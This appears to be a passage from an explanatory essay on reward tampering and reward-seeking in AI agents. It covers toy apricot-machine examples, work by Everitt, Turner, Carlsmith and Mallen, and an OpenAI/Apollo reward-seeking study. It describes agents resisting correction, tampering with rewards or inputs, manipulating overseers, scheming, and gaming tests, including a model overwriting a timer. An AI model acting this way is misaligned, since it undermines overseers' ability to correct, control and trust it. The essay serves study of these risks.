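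For a standard agent, the first action can affect the next reward by two paths. It can change the state of the world, as when the agent puts an apricot on the plate and is rewarded for it. It can also change the reward function installed at the next step, as when the agent rewrites the code to return a high number. The diagram for the new agent removes this second path because the arrows into every diamond come from the function installed now, which was there before the agent acted and so can't be changed by any action.

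Suppose the reward function gives 1 for each step with an apricot on the plate, and 100 steps remain. A standard agent expects a total reward of 100 if it replaces the function with one that always returns 1. The new agent predicts that after the replacement it would have no reason to put an apricot on the plate, so its current function gives that future a score of 0.

Rewriting the function may still affect the score indirectly, because it changes the agent's later actions and therefore the later states that the current function scores. An agent that takes this effect into account has a reason to keep its function as it is, even if the function is wrong. Suppose someone has mistakenly programmed the machine to value nectarines, and the owner will arrive in 10 steps to correct it. If the machine lets the owner in, it expects 10 steps with a nectarine on the plate, followed by 90 without.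 If it spends 5 steps locking the door, it expects 95 with a nectarine, so it locks the door.

An agent can also plan as if it will always use its current reward function to choose its actions. This agent expects a reward of 100 if it ignores the owner and 95 if it locks the door, so it leaves the door alone. When the owner changes the function, the agent starts pursuing apricots. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user. An agent that takes changes to its function into account walks around the user and gathers rocks, while an agent that ignores them when planning walks past the user and gathers diamonds.

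An agent that is indifferent to correction has no reason to protect its reward function from the owner, but it also has no reason to protect it from a software fault or an intruder. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that whether to build such an agent depends on whether accidents or mistakes in the original function are the greater worry. They add that familiar algorithms may already differ in this respect. Some versions of SARSA, which estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, may take later changes into account, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available next action, may ignore them.

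The results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other programs can read the function, the agent may have a reason to change it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.

### Three apricot machines

Protecting the reward function from being rewritten doesn't protect its inputs. In another version of the grid, the function's input covers only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to this input, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A function that counts the diamonds in its input gives its highest score when fakes cover all four tiles.

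In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) recommends applying the utility function to the agent's model of the world instead of to its observations. He compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his family. He cares about them now, so he judges that outcome bad, whatever his future self would feel.

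The table compares three apricot machines. The first maximises the reward it receives when an observer, who watches the plate directly, presses a button. The second applies its current function to the images it expects from its camera. The third applies its current function to the state of the plate that its world model predicts. The entries show whether each plan would raise the machine's score.

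| Plan | Maximises received reward | Scores camera images | Scores the modelled plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a real apricot on the plate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use a wax apricot that looks real | Yes | Yes | No, if the model distinguishes wax from fruit |
| Tape the button or overwrite the stored reward | Yes | No | No |
| Put a photograph in front of the camera | No | Yes | No |
| Rewrite the code that calculates the score | Yes | No | No |
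| Stop the owner correcting that code | Yes, if the correction would reduce its reward | Only if it plans around later changes | Only if it plans around later changes |

The second machine gains nothing from the button, but it will block its own camera if it no longer needs to see. The third has no reason to use the photograph, because its model predicts that the plate behind the photograph will be empty.

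The third machine works only if its function interprets the model correctly. Suppose the model represents what is on the plate with two numbers, where (0.9, 0.1) means a 90% chance of an apricot. If further training reverses the order, the same function will reward an empty plate. A machine that takes later changes into account when planning may therefore resist retraining of its model as well as correction of its function. If the function wrongly gives high reward to some unusual states of the model, the machine also has a reason to bring those states about, which is a form of reward gaming that targets the model.

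Hibbard acknowledges that his method needs an accurate world model, but replies that an inaccurate one causes much simpler disasters, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair reply about errors that affect the agent's predictions, but a model can predict every observation correctly without representing the difference the owner cares about. Everitt and colleagues point out that if no possible observation would reveal whether the task was done, nothing in a model's training on observations would lead it to record the answer. If nothing the machine could do would reveal that the apricot was wax, the third machine would be no better than the second.

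### Learning a goal without being able to choose it

When people keep training the reward function while the agent works, the agent may have a reason to influence the result. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when this happens, using the example of a child deciding whether to be a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career the parent names. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 for adopting it and 1 for adopting medicine.

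If the parents agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. Formally, the environment μ fixes the probability of each reward function R, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all possible environments μ.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. This learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn. Such an agent may even choose an action that is certain to score lower under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother requires a journey that lowers the score by 2 points in either career. For a future banker, asking the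 father scores 10 and asking the mother scores 8. For a future doctor, the scores are 1 and −1. The child still asks the mother, because she will say "banker" and the child will score 8, whereas the father would say "doctor" and the child would score 1.

A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of learning "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the child's choice still determines the result. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. White's victory and black's victory each still have a one-half chance of becoming its goal, so the process is unriggable.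 But the agent will make the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. The first treats the user's wishes as a fixed but unknown fact, with feedback as evidence about them. The agent then has a reason to make feedback more informative and no reason to bias it. But the designer has to specify how the user's wishes produce the feedback, and the agent can't check that specification because it never observes the wishes directly. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

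The second way is to use the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The apricot machine would pursue what its owner would have wanted if it had stood still, so it couldn't change its goal by flattering or threatening the owner. But if the machine starts throwing unwanted fruit out of the window and the owner adds a rule against it, the machine may ignore the rule, because the owner wouldn't have added it if the machine had stood still.

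Both kinds of agent also have a reason to learn faster, and Everitt and colleagues warn that one might forcibly interrogate the user to do so. They suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its learning process, so that the user can switch off the learning if it causes trouble.

### Silver and Sutton's adaptable reward

David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a less formal version of learned reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents to learn mainly from long interaction with the world instead of from human data. The reward would come from grounded signals, their term for measurements of real consequences, such as heart rate, exam results or profit. A neural network would combine these signals to suit the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might reward changes in heart rate, sleep and steps walked, then adjust the combination according to whether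 the user was satisfied.

Silver and Sutton think this would let a small amount of human feedback direct a large amount of independent learning. They also see a safety benefit. If an agent rewarded for producing paperclips began to use too many resources, signs of human concern could change its reward before it did serious harm. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set for one another, and accept that the approach doesn't guarantee alignment.

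Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, criticises the proposal in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that a capable planner would pursue both the measurements and the user's approval by any means that worked, including deception and manipulation. He adds that revising the reward by trial and error wouldn't help once the agent could foresee the revisions, because it could hide whatever would cause concern or stop people from making them. Byrnes considers designing a reward function without this flaw an open research problem.

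Silver and Sutton partly answer this by saying that learning from the physical world takes time, which may slow the pace of improvement. Slower improvement would give people longer to notice a bad reward function, but it doesn't affect an agent's reasons for deceiving them. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the agent can influence the process that sets its reward, since the user's feedback depends on what the agent does and says. Byrnes's objection is strongest against an agent that plans around future changes to its reward. An agent that ignored such changes would have no reason to prevent them, but Silver and Sutton don't propose a method for building one.

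### BoMAI and the limits of a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) takes the opposite approach. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, is in a sealed room with a human operator. It still maximises reward, but only for the current episode, which ends before anything it has done can affect the outside world. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Pressing the button that opens the door gives the agent a reward of 0 for every remaining step and ends the episode before the door opens.

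The sealed room leaves one loophole, because the computer stores the rewards in memory. The agent might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory cell holding this episode's reward. Whether the agent would find this worthwhile depends on whether its model equates reward with what the operator typed (the distal hypothesis) or with what the memory finally contains (the proximal hypothesis).

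Cohen and colleagues try to make the agent initially favor models in which the outside world can't affect the current reward. They multiply a model's weight by a factor β, less than 1, for each unit of memory that the model uses during an episode. If β is 0.5, ten extra units reduce the weight about a thousandfold. The favored models should use less memory because they may hold the outside world fixed until the door opens, while models in which that world can affect the current reward have to track it during the episode.

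The proof assumes that, among sufficiently accurate models, all the dangerous ones need more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues report that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, which is consistent with the assumption but far from enough to prove it. If the assumption holds, a severe enough penalty makes BoMAI as likely as desired to eventually use only harmless models. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its reward.

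They also consider whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. For the lesser problem of convincing but wrong answers, they suggest asking in later episodes for the best argument against an earlier proposal.

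### Finding the apricot in the world model

A goal about the world avoids these restrictions, but the designers have to connect the goal to the agent's world model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines this with a deliberately simple goal, making as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and the agent's score is the total time carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms.

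Even with a definition of "diamond", nobody knows how to make AIXI pursue diamonds. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict its inputs, such as the stream of data from a webcam. A designer knows what the predicted webcam data mean, but the rest of the program could represent the world in any format, so there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in that world. If the designer instead made the goal webcam images of diamonds, the agent would just put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

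Suppose instead that the designers fix the format of the agent's hypotheses. They know about atoms but have not discovered nuclei, so the agent can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms. Carbon is "type 6", and the utility function counts type-6 atoms bound to four others of type 6. The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. None of its hypotheses contains nuclei, so its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls its webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer. Its utility function would not count diamonds in our universe, because they are not made of indivisible atoms.

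A sensible agent would decide that carbon had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that there isn't even a candidate formula for it. The step can also involve a judgement about values, such as whether carbon-14, which the agent discovers has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. The problem would probably arise long before any revolution in physics, since a practical agent would use models at several levels of detail and might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

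A commenter on the article objects that the problem comes largely from the example, because nobody would specify a real goal by writing down a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that if an agent can learn what "diamond" means from experience, the same process should update the meaning when the agent's model of physics changes. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem, but finds this a strange way to describe it.

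However, learning what the reward stands for from examples brings back the reward channel, because the agent can learn what produces the labels instead. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects in front of an AI's camera, and another presses a button whenever there is a strawberry. Suppose the second person mislabels 10 of 1,000 examples, through a slip or by mistaking something else for a strawberry. The concept "strawberry" then fits 990 of the labels, while "whatever makes this person press the button" can fit all 1,000 because it also covers the mistakes. A learner that understands people well enough will therefore find that the wrong concept fits better.

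Designers could limit the complexity of the concept the AI learns or forbid it to refer to the person with the button. But the AI might then find a very complicated property of the objects that amounts to a description of how the person reacts to them. Designers could also have the AI ask which concept they meant. It would have to ask in words, because if it tested the difference by pressing the button itself, the result would always support the wrong answer.

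### What a test would have to show

Arbital proposed, but did not test, a toy problem in which removing a limit on the agent's outputs gives it easier ways to get the reward. A successful agent would keep pursuing the goal after the limit was removed and would use its new actions to achieve it more effectively. Requiring the agent to use its new actions rules out agents that seem to succeed only because the designer stopped them from learning.

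In the test, the agent must also be able to interfere with all of its inputs, including any extra signal that warns of tampering. If one camera always showed the plate accurately, an agent that aimed only at that camera's image would pass the test and then fail in a world where it could cover the lens. Arbital adds that the simulated person who labels the examples should make regular mistakes, so that the test can distinguish an agent that has learned the goal from one that has learned to predict the labels.

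One approach is to have the agent identify the goal as a particular cause of its inputs while it can observe those inputs but not yet interfere with them. The other is to train it not to tamper. The designer would repeatedly give the agent new actions that offered fake ways to earn reward, marking each fake with an extra signal. The designer would then turn the signal off and keep adding actions to see whether the agent had learned to avoid fakes in general.

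Yudkowsky thought the second approach easier to try but less likely to solve the underlying problem, because the agent might learn only not to tamper with the button. One could test for this by having somebody else tape the button down. An agent whose goal is apricots on the plate should keep putting them there, whereas one that has learned only to leave the button alone could stop working and collect the reward.

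## Whether training on reward produces an agent that wants reward

In the arguments about reward tampering, the agent wants reward from the start. AIXI maximises it by definition, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume an agent that plans to get as much of it as possible. But developers don't write aims like these into a neural network. They run an algorithm that adjusts the network after each graded trial, and the network's aims, if it has any, are a by-product of those adjustments. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that this process probably won't produce an agent that mainly wants reward.

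### What reward does in a policy-gradient update

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the returns that followed its actions. REINFORCE is one of the simplest, and GRPO, which developers use on language models, belongs to the same family. After the agent takes action a in state s, REINFORCE changes the network's weights, θ, by the rule

θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇log π(a | s).

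π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action it took, and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. G is the return that followed the action, b is a baseline such as the average return, and α is a small number that sets the pace of learning. The update makes the action more likely if the return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

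An apricot machine could have a policy with a single weight, θ. It reaches for an apricot with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise stays still, so it reaches half the time when θ is 0. If it reaches from that starting point, the direction term is 0.5. With α at 1 and b at 0, a return of 1 moves θ to 0.5 and raises the probability of reaching to about 62%. A return of 2 moves θ to 1 and raises it to about 73%, while a return of 0 leaves θ unchanged.

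The return is a multiplier in the training software's update rule. The policy maps a camera frame to a probability, and the rule works whether or not anything inside the policy represents reward. In a large network, the rule adjusts every weight that affected the action, whatever those weights were computing. It strengthens whichever part of the network moved the arm, whether that part detects apricots or predicts when the observer will press the button.

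Like other model-free methods, the rule learns only from actions the agent has taken, so it can make an untried action more likely only as a side effect of other changes.

Sam Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, compares reinforcement learning to testing a hundred dogs, breeding those that sit and killing the rest, instead of the usual comparison to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. This produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. The analogy isn't exact, because the update edits one network instead of choosing among many, and a designer can also feed past rewards into the network as an input. But it explains an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. Training had favoured "go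 to the coin" and "go right" equally, because both earned the reward.

### Turner's case against reward optimisers

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. An apricot machine would qualify if it reliably chose a button press with an empty plate over an apricot with no button press. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so a reward optimiser doesn't need to represent reward explicitly.

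Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking "eating this will activate my reward circuitry", learning would have strengthened that thought too, and repetition could turn them into someone who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen, but he thinks most thoughts that come before a reward are about the world, so learning mostly strengthens those.

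Turner applies this to a robot that gets reward, at the press of a button, whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training builds up routines for spotting, grabbing and binning rubbish. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since training has never strengthened any thought of getting updates. The robot might even avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would train the robot to stop binning rubbish. Agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function avoid rewriting that function for the same reason. Turner also quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who says the robot might still take control of the button to stop people from changing its aims, so an agent that doesn't want reward can still have a reason to interfere with the reward channel.

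One objection is that reinforcement learning provably converges on the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that the proofs apply to methods that take every state into account. If they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine highly rewarding would end up crossing the world to get it. Real agents don't try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

Contrary to another objection, selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people whose main aim is to pass on their genes. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours "reach the goal", "reach red things" and "get reward" equally.

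Turner also concludes that rewards simply change the network, or as he puts it, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In his view they neither define a goal nor provide evidence about one, even if a supervisor treats them that way. On this view, a designer should ask what habits of thought a series of rewards will build, and worry less about whether the reward function would be safe to maximise. This would be hard to act on, because nobody can reliably predict which habits will result. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that designers can still assume that rewarding an agent for lying will tend to make it less honest.

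The essay's title is stronger than its claim, because Turner expects intelligent agents to have some desire for reward as a secondary motive. This may not be very reassuring, since an agent that cares mostly about rubbish and a little about reward might still tamper with its reward when it can do so without giving up any rubbish.

### Planners, inner planners and developers

In the comments on Turner's essay, Jacob Cannell pointed out that Turner's argument does not cover an agent built to search for plans with high predicted reward. He argued that an agent that can foresee how an update would change it must have a predictive model, and that it could use the same model to foresee reward and pursue it. Turner replied that people noticed that indulging in a vice makes them more likely to indulge in it again long before they knew anything about the brain's reward circuits. An agent might avoid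 a tempting reward for similar reasons, though he was not sure how often this would happen.

Byrnes sides with Cannell for the brain-like systems he studies. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes agents that plan with a world model while a learning algorithm makes their motives approximate future reward ever more closely. He expects the motives to fit the reward function too well, so that the agents exploit the function's errors. For example, if the reward function includes human feedback, the agents may force people to give positive feedback.

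In a note added in September 2023, Turner wrote that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. This leaves out AIXI, which he had already set aside as a reward maximiser by construction, and planners like those Byrnes describes. The essay still applies to most of the reinforcement learning that developers do on language models.

However, a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. If the network receives its recent rewards as input, a policy-gradient method can train it to switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls. It will keep switching even if its weights are then frozen, because it has learned to use reward as information about which lever to pull. Researchers in meta-learning, the study of systems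 that learn how to learn, have trained networks like this. The lever task can't show whether the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the task has no goal apart from the reward.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, thinks that training would favour the pursuit of reward in capable networks. In his reply to Turner, he argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Say the observer sometimes overlooks apricots on the far side of the plate. A machine that wants apricots on the plate puts them anywhere and gets a press 95% of the time, while a machine that predicts what the observer will notice puts them all on the near side and gets a press 99% of the time. Every such flaw in the observer's judgement favours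 the second machine. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that, in training from human feedback, reasoning about what will please the rater can almost always earn a little more reward.

The first machine could also close the gap by learning a habit of using the near side, without representing the observer. Whether such habits are enough depends on how varied the training is. A few will be enough if the machine works for one observer, but if it works for thousands, each with different blind spots, it may do better to work out what the current observer will reward.

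The dispute then depends on exploration, since training can't strengthen a way of thinking that never occurs. Wei Dai, another commenter, described how a desire for reward might begin. An agent that receives its reward as an input becomes curious about the number, notices that its own behaviour affects it, and asks whether trying to raise it would be good or bad. It may answer "bad", but training could then shift the answer towards "good", because that answer would bring more reward. Pope objected that a policy-gradient method can't favour an answer for reward it has yet to produce. If the agent never answers "good" and acts on it, no return ever follows that answer. Matthew Gray replied that the agent would probably get hooked on reward the first time it considered trying harder to get it. Turner thought that simpler habits might already be collecting the reward, leaving little for the new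 motive to add.

An intelligent agent might also deliberately avoid exploring. Byrnes suggested that an agent which had come to like completing tasks could foresee that certain actions would change its motives, and so never take them. Christiano thought this would preserve a desire to complete the task only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Daniel Filan doubted that the agent would avoid those actions, because he thought training in a complicated environment should strengthen its habit of trying new things in case they turn out well.

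Developers also select among systems when they compare algorithms, settings and finished models and keep the ones that score highest. A comment on Turner's essay quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote in 2019 that reinforcement learning systems are "subject to variation and selection by developers". This selection could favour reward optimisers even if a single training run did not. But Drexler was arguing that reinforcement learning systems are not reward-seekers. Developers can also choose models for reasons other than their scores.

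### Reward hacking and the two senses of "reward"

By 2025 language models were often finding ways to pass tests without doing the work, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 essay. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he replies that "reward hacking" covers two things. One is reward optimisation, in which a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function. The other is specification gaming (also called reward gaming), such as writing the expected answers to the unit tests into a program. Turner says that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which his essay was not about. He adds that in an experiment designed to lead a Claude model step by step towards altering its own reward function, the model almost never did so.

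Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself. He says he would count himself wrong if a system trained without instructions to pursue reward chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

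The clearest difference between these two senses is where the agent intervenes. Hard-coding the answers into a program leaves the reward function alone, but overwriting the stored reward does not. Some cases are harder to classify, such as one from the discussion of Turner's later essay. A commenter describes a model that was supposed to make a function run quickly but instead overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. Another replies that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the model had not touched the function itself. By the definitions of Everitt and colleagues, this is input tampering. It also goes beyond clever test-passing, because the model changed the instrument that measured its success.

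The distinction is less useful once a model reasons about its grader. Suppose two models hard-code the tests' expected answers into their programs. One treats "make the tests pass" as the task. The other has worked out that the grader only runs those tests, and it would do whatever the grader rewarded. Turner's classification puts both programs under specification gaming, but the second model acted for the sake of reward. Turner says that reward optimisation can occur without tampering and that nobody knows how to test reliably for a model's reasons. Hard-coded answers therefore don't show whether a model is pursuing reward.

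Reading a model's reasoning may not settle whether it wants reward. Turner points out that a model writing "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems think. It may also want reward, either as a step towards something else or for its own sake.

One commenter describes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as an intermediate case. In their view, o3 wanted to solve the task, but its idea of "the task" was closer to what earned reward than to what the user meant, and could include tampering with the test code. They doubted that o3 would overwrite its own reward directly if it could. Another commenter asked whether the difference matters, since a chance to do so would be rare. It could matter a good deal for safeguards, because stronger protection for the stored reward would stop a model that wants the reward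 itself but not one that wants tests to pass.

### Four motives with the same training record

Four apricot machines could earn identical rewards throughout training. The first wants an apricot on the plate, which is what its owner intended. The second wants something round and orange on the plate, and apricots are the only such things in training. The third wants reward for its own sake. The fourth wants to run an orchard one day and collects reward now because it expects its owner to keep and promote a machine that scores well. They would respond differently to situations that training didn't include.

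| What the machine wants | An orange is closer than the apricot | The owner sincerely offers reward for an empty plate | It can tape down the button unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apricot on the plate | Fetches the apricot | Prefers to leave the apricot there | Has no reason to |
| Something round and orange on the plate | Fetches the orange | Prefers to leave the apricot there | Has no reason to |
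| Reward for itself | Fetches the apricot | Empties the plate | Tapes it down |
| Reward as a means to later influence | Fetches the apricot | Does whatever makes its owner more likely to keep it | Tapes it down only if that helps its later aim |

These machines roughly match the classes in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a study of deceptive AI. Carlsmith calls the fourth kind a schemer. To become one, a model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must also care about what happens after the episode, which he defines as the period over which training actually pressures it to do well, and believe that getting reward now will bring more power to it, or to other AIs, later. The third kind wants reward only within the episode, so it has no such long-term plan. Carlsmith adds that a real model may mix these motives.

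An observer could not tell from a log of the training rewards which machine earned them, because reward depends on what a machine does and not on why. The update creates no pressure to replace one motive with another while both lead to equally rewarded actions. A supervisor can expose the second machine and weaken its motive by adding oranges to the training set. But the third and fourth machines can recognise what the supervisor wants in each new exercise and provide it.

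Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, turn this into a general method. They assess how much influence over the deployed model a motive gains through the behaviour it causes in training. A motive is maximally fit if it gains as much of this influence as possible. In their simplified picture of training, maximally fit motives include wanting reward, wanting something that requires being selected (as a schemer does), and a correctly weighted mix of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the user.

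The intended motive earns the most reward only if the reward has no flaws. If the observer can't tell wax apricots from real ones, and wax ones are quicker to handle, a machine that handles only real apricots earns less reward than the other kinds. Training then pushes the machine away from what the owner wanted. The intended motive may still survive, because training rarely finds the behaviour with the highest possible reward. Many current models finish training without trying a hack that would have earned more reward.

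Since several motives can fit the rewards equally well, other influences must decide which one a model learns, and they favour different motives. The text a model trains on before reinforcement learning may favour human-like or intended motives. Many long-term goals could lead to scheming, which suggests to some researchers that schemers are more likely, although a commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's article objects that counting goals means little without knowing which ones a network tends to learn. A schemer also has to reason from its goal to the need for reward every time, while a model that wants reward directly can skip this step. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer needs a provision to stop seeking reward when that no longer serves its goal. Training never uses this provision, so it may disappear and leave a model that simply wants reward.

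Carlsmith sees two further obstacles to scheming, though he regards neither as decisive. Training penalises a long-term goal whenever the model gives up reward to pursue it. A schemer also has to expect that performing well in training will preserve its goal, but training keeps adjusting the network and may change the goal anyway.

Developers can look for differences outside ordinary training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to remove the motive. A model that schemes to stay in use should refuse, because accepting would reveal that it is misaligned. A refusal therefore shows only that a model doesn't want reward above everything else, and developers who discard the models that accept may remove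 the reward-seekers but keep the schemers along with the well-behaved models.

A model's motive affects how it behaves after training. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen argues that a capable model with a single, coherent desire for reward would look for new ways to get it as its opportunities grew. A model that hacks its tests out of a collection of narrow habits is less likely to carry out an unfamiliar plan. A schemer might try to disable oversight or influence the training of later models. Mallen warns that the method leaves out a model's reflection on its own aims, which might matter more than the selection the method describes.

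Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about what a model wants. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from a model's behaviour or from its internals. Mallen and Shlegeris partly avoid this problem by treating a motive as a way to predict what a model will do, without assuming that anything inside the model corresponds to it. Tests can then distinguish the four machines, because they make different choices in at least some situations. But if a model's choices don't consistently follow any of the four patterns, asking which motive it has may not help to predict them.

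### What people suggest about learning from reward

Both sides cite humans as evidence, since people learn from reward in the brain yet often refuse to stimulate it directly. Many people avoid addictive drugs, and many say they would turn down a machine that gave them a lifetime of simulated pleasure. Turner explains this with the same reasoning he applies to his rubbish robot. People learn to care about particular things, such as their dogs, and foresee that addiction would make them stop caring about those things. If learning from reward mostly doesn't make people pursue it above all else, it needn't make a trained network do so either.

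Turner also considers people the best evidence against his view, because some of them value reward strongly. He suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. His essay defines a reward optimiser by almost exactly this choice. But the choice is evidence against his view only if pleasure is the signal that trains the brain, and Turner says he doesn't know how the two are related.

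Gray found the human evidence alarming because people do become addicted. People often avoid heroin because they have heard what it did to others, but he doubted that such warnings would protect a superintelligence. Turner thought similar information would be useful to an AI too, if it came before the AI could press the button. He also thought that, since people vary widely in their susceptibility to addiction, designers who knew what they were doing could make an AI's susceptibility very low.

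Some commenters on Turner's later essay interpret people's restraint around drugs differently. One suggests that people avoid drugs mainly because drugs are a bad way to get reward over a lifetime, and that many would try a reliable method. Another points to obesity, which they attribute to people making food ever more rewarding. This commenter adds that drugs make people less capable, but pursuing reward may make an AI more capable, so training would be less likely to discourage it.

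Christiano considers the whole comparison weak evidence because he doubts that reward explains everything people want. For example, the fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed don't look to him like results of learning from an internal reward. Byrnes gives reward a larger role, though not the only one, and Mallen attributes much of human motivation to culture.

People show that an intelligent learner can receive rewards all its life without wanting them above everything else. But people can avoid some rewards that would change what they want, as when someone stays away from heroin and so never develops a craving for it. A network in training has less control over what it learns from, because the algorithm samples its actions partly at random and updates the weights whether or not the network's current goals favor the change.

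## What experiments on language models have found

A model that follows its grader can have the same training record as one that follows its developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study is a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

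Two of the four apricot machines are reward-seekers by this definition: the one that pursues reward for its own sake and the one that collects reward to gain influence later. The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon for points is not a reward-seeker, because it could earn the points without representing whatever awarded them. The study's definition of a grader also includes a monitor that watches the model while it is in use.

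Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking by reading the reasoning of two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from the development of OpenAI's o3. In tests built to bring out reward-seeking, the checkpoints discussed a grader in 30–32% of trials but acted to satisfy one in 39–42%, so reading their reasoning would miss some cases. In one trial, a note attached to the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a late checkpoint gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one.

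Tests like this one state the grader's preference openly, and a capable model may recognise them as tests. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, recognised that it was being tested when the grader and the user wanted different things, and it wrote its code the way the user wanted. In another trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its answer seemed loyal to the user but was motivated by reward.

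### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Suppose the apricot machine's observer and owner disagree about which side of the plate an apricot should go on. One copy of the machine learns that the observer rewards the left side and the owner prefers the right. A second copy learns the reverse. The machine follows the observer if the first copy then uses the left side and the second uses the right, and it follows the owner if they do the opposite.

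Højmark and colleagues did the same with programming style:

1. They chose a feature with two exclusive options and no correct answer. For example, a Python program can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop.
2. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions, and another in which OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
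3. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers.
4. They trained a copy of the model under study to predict the text of both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in all.
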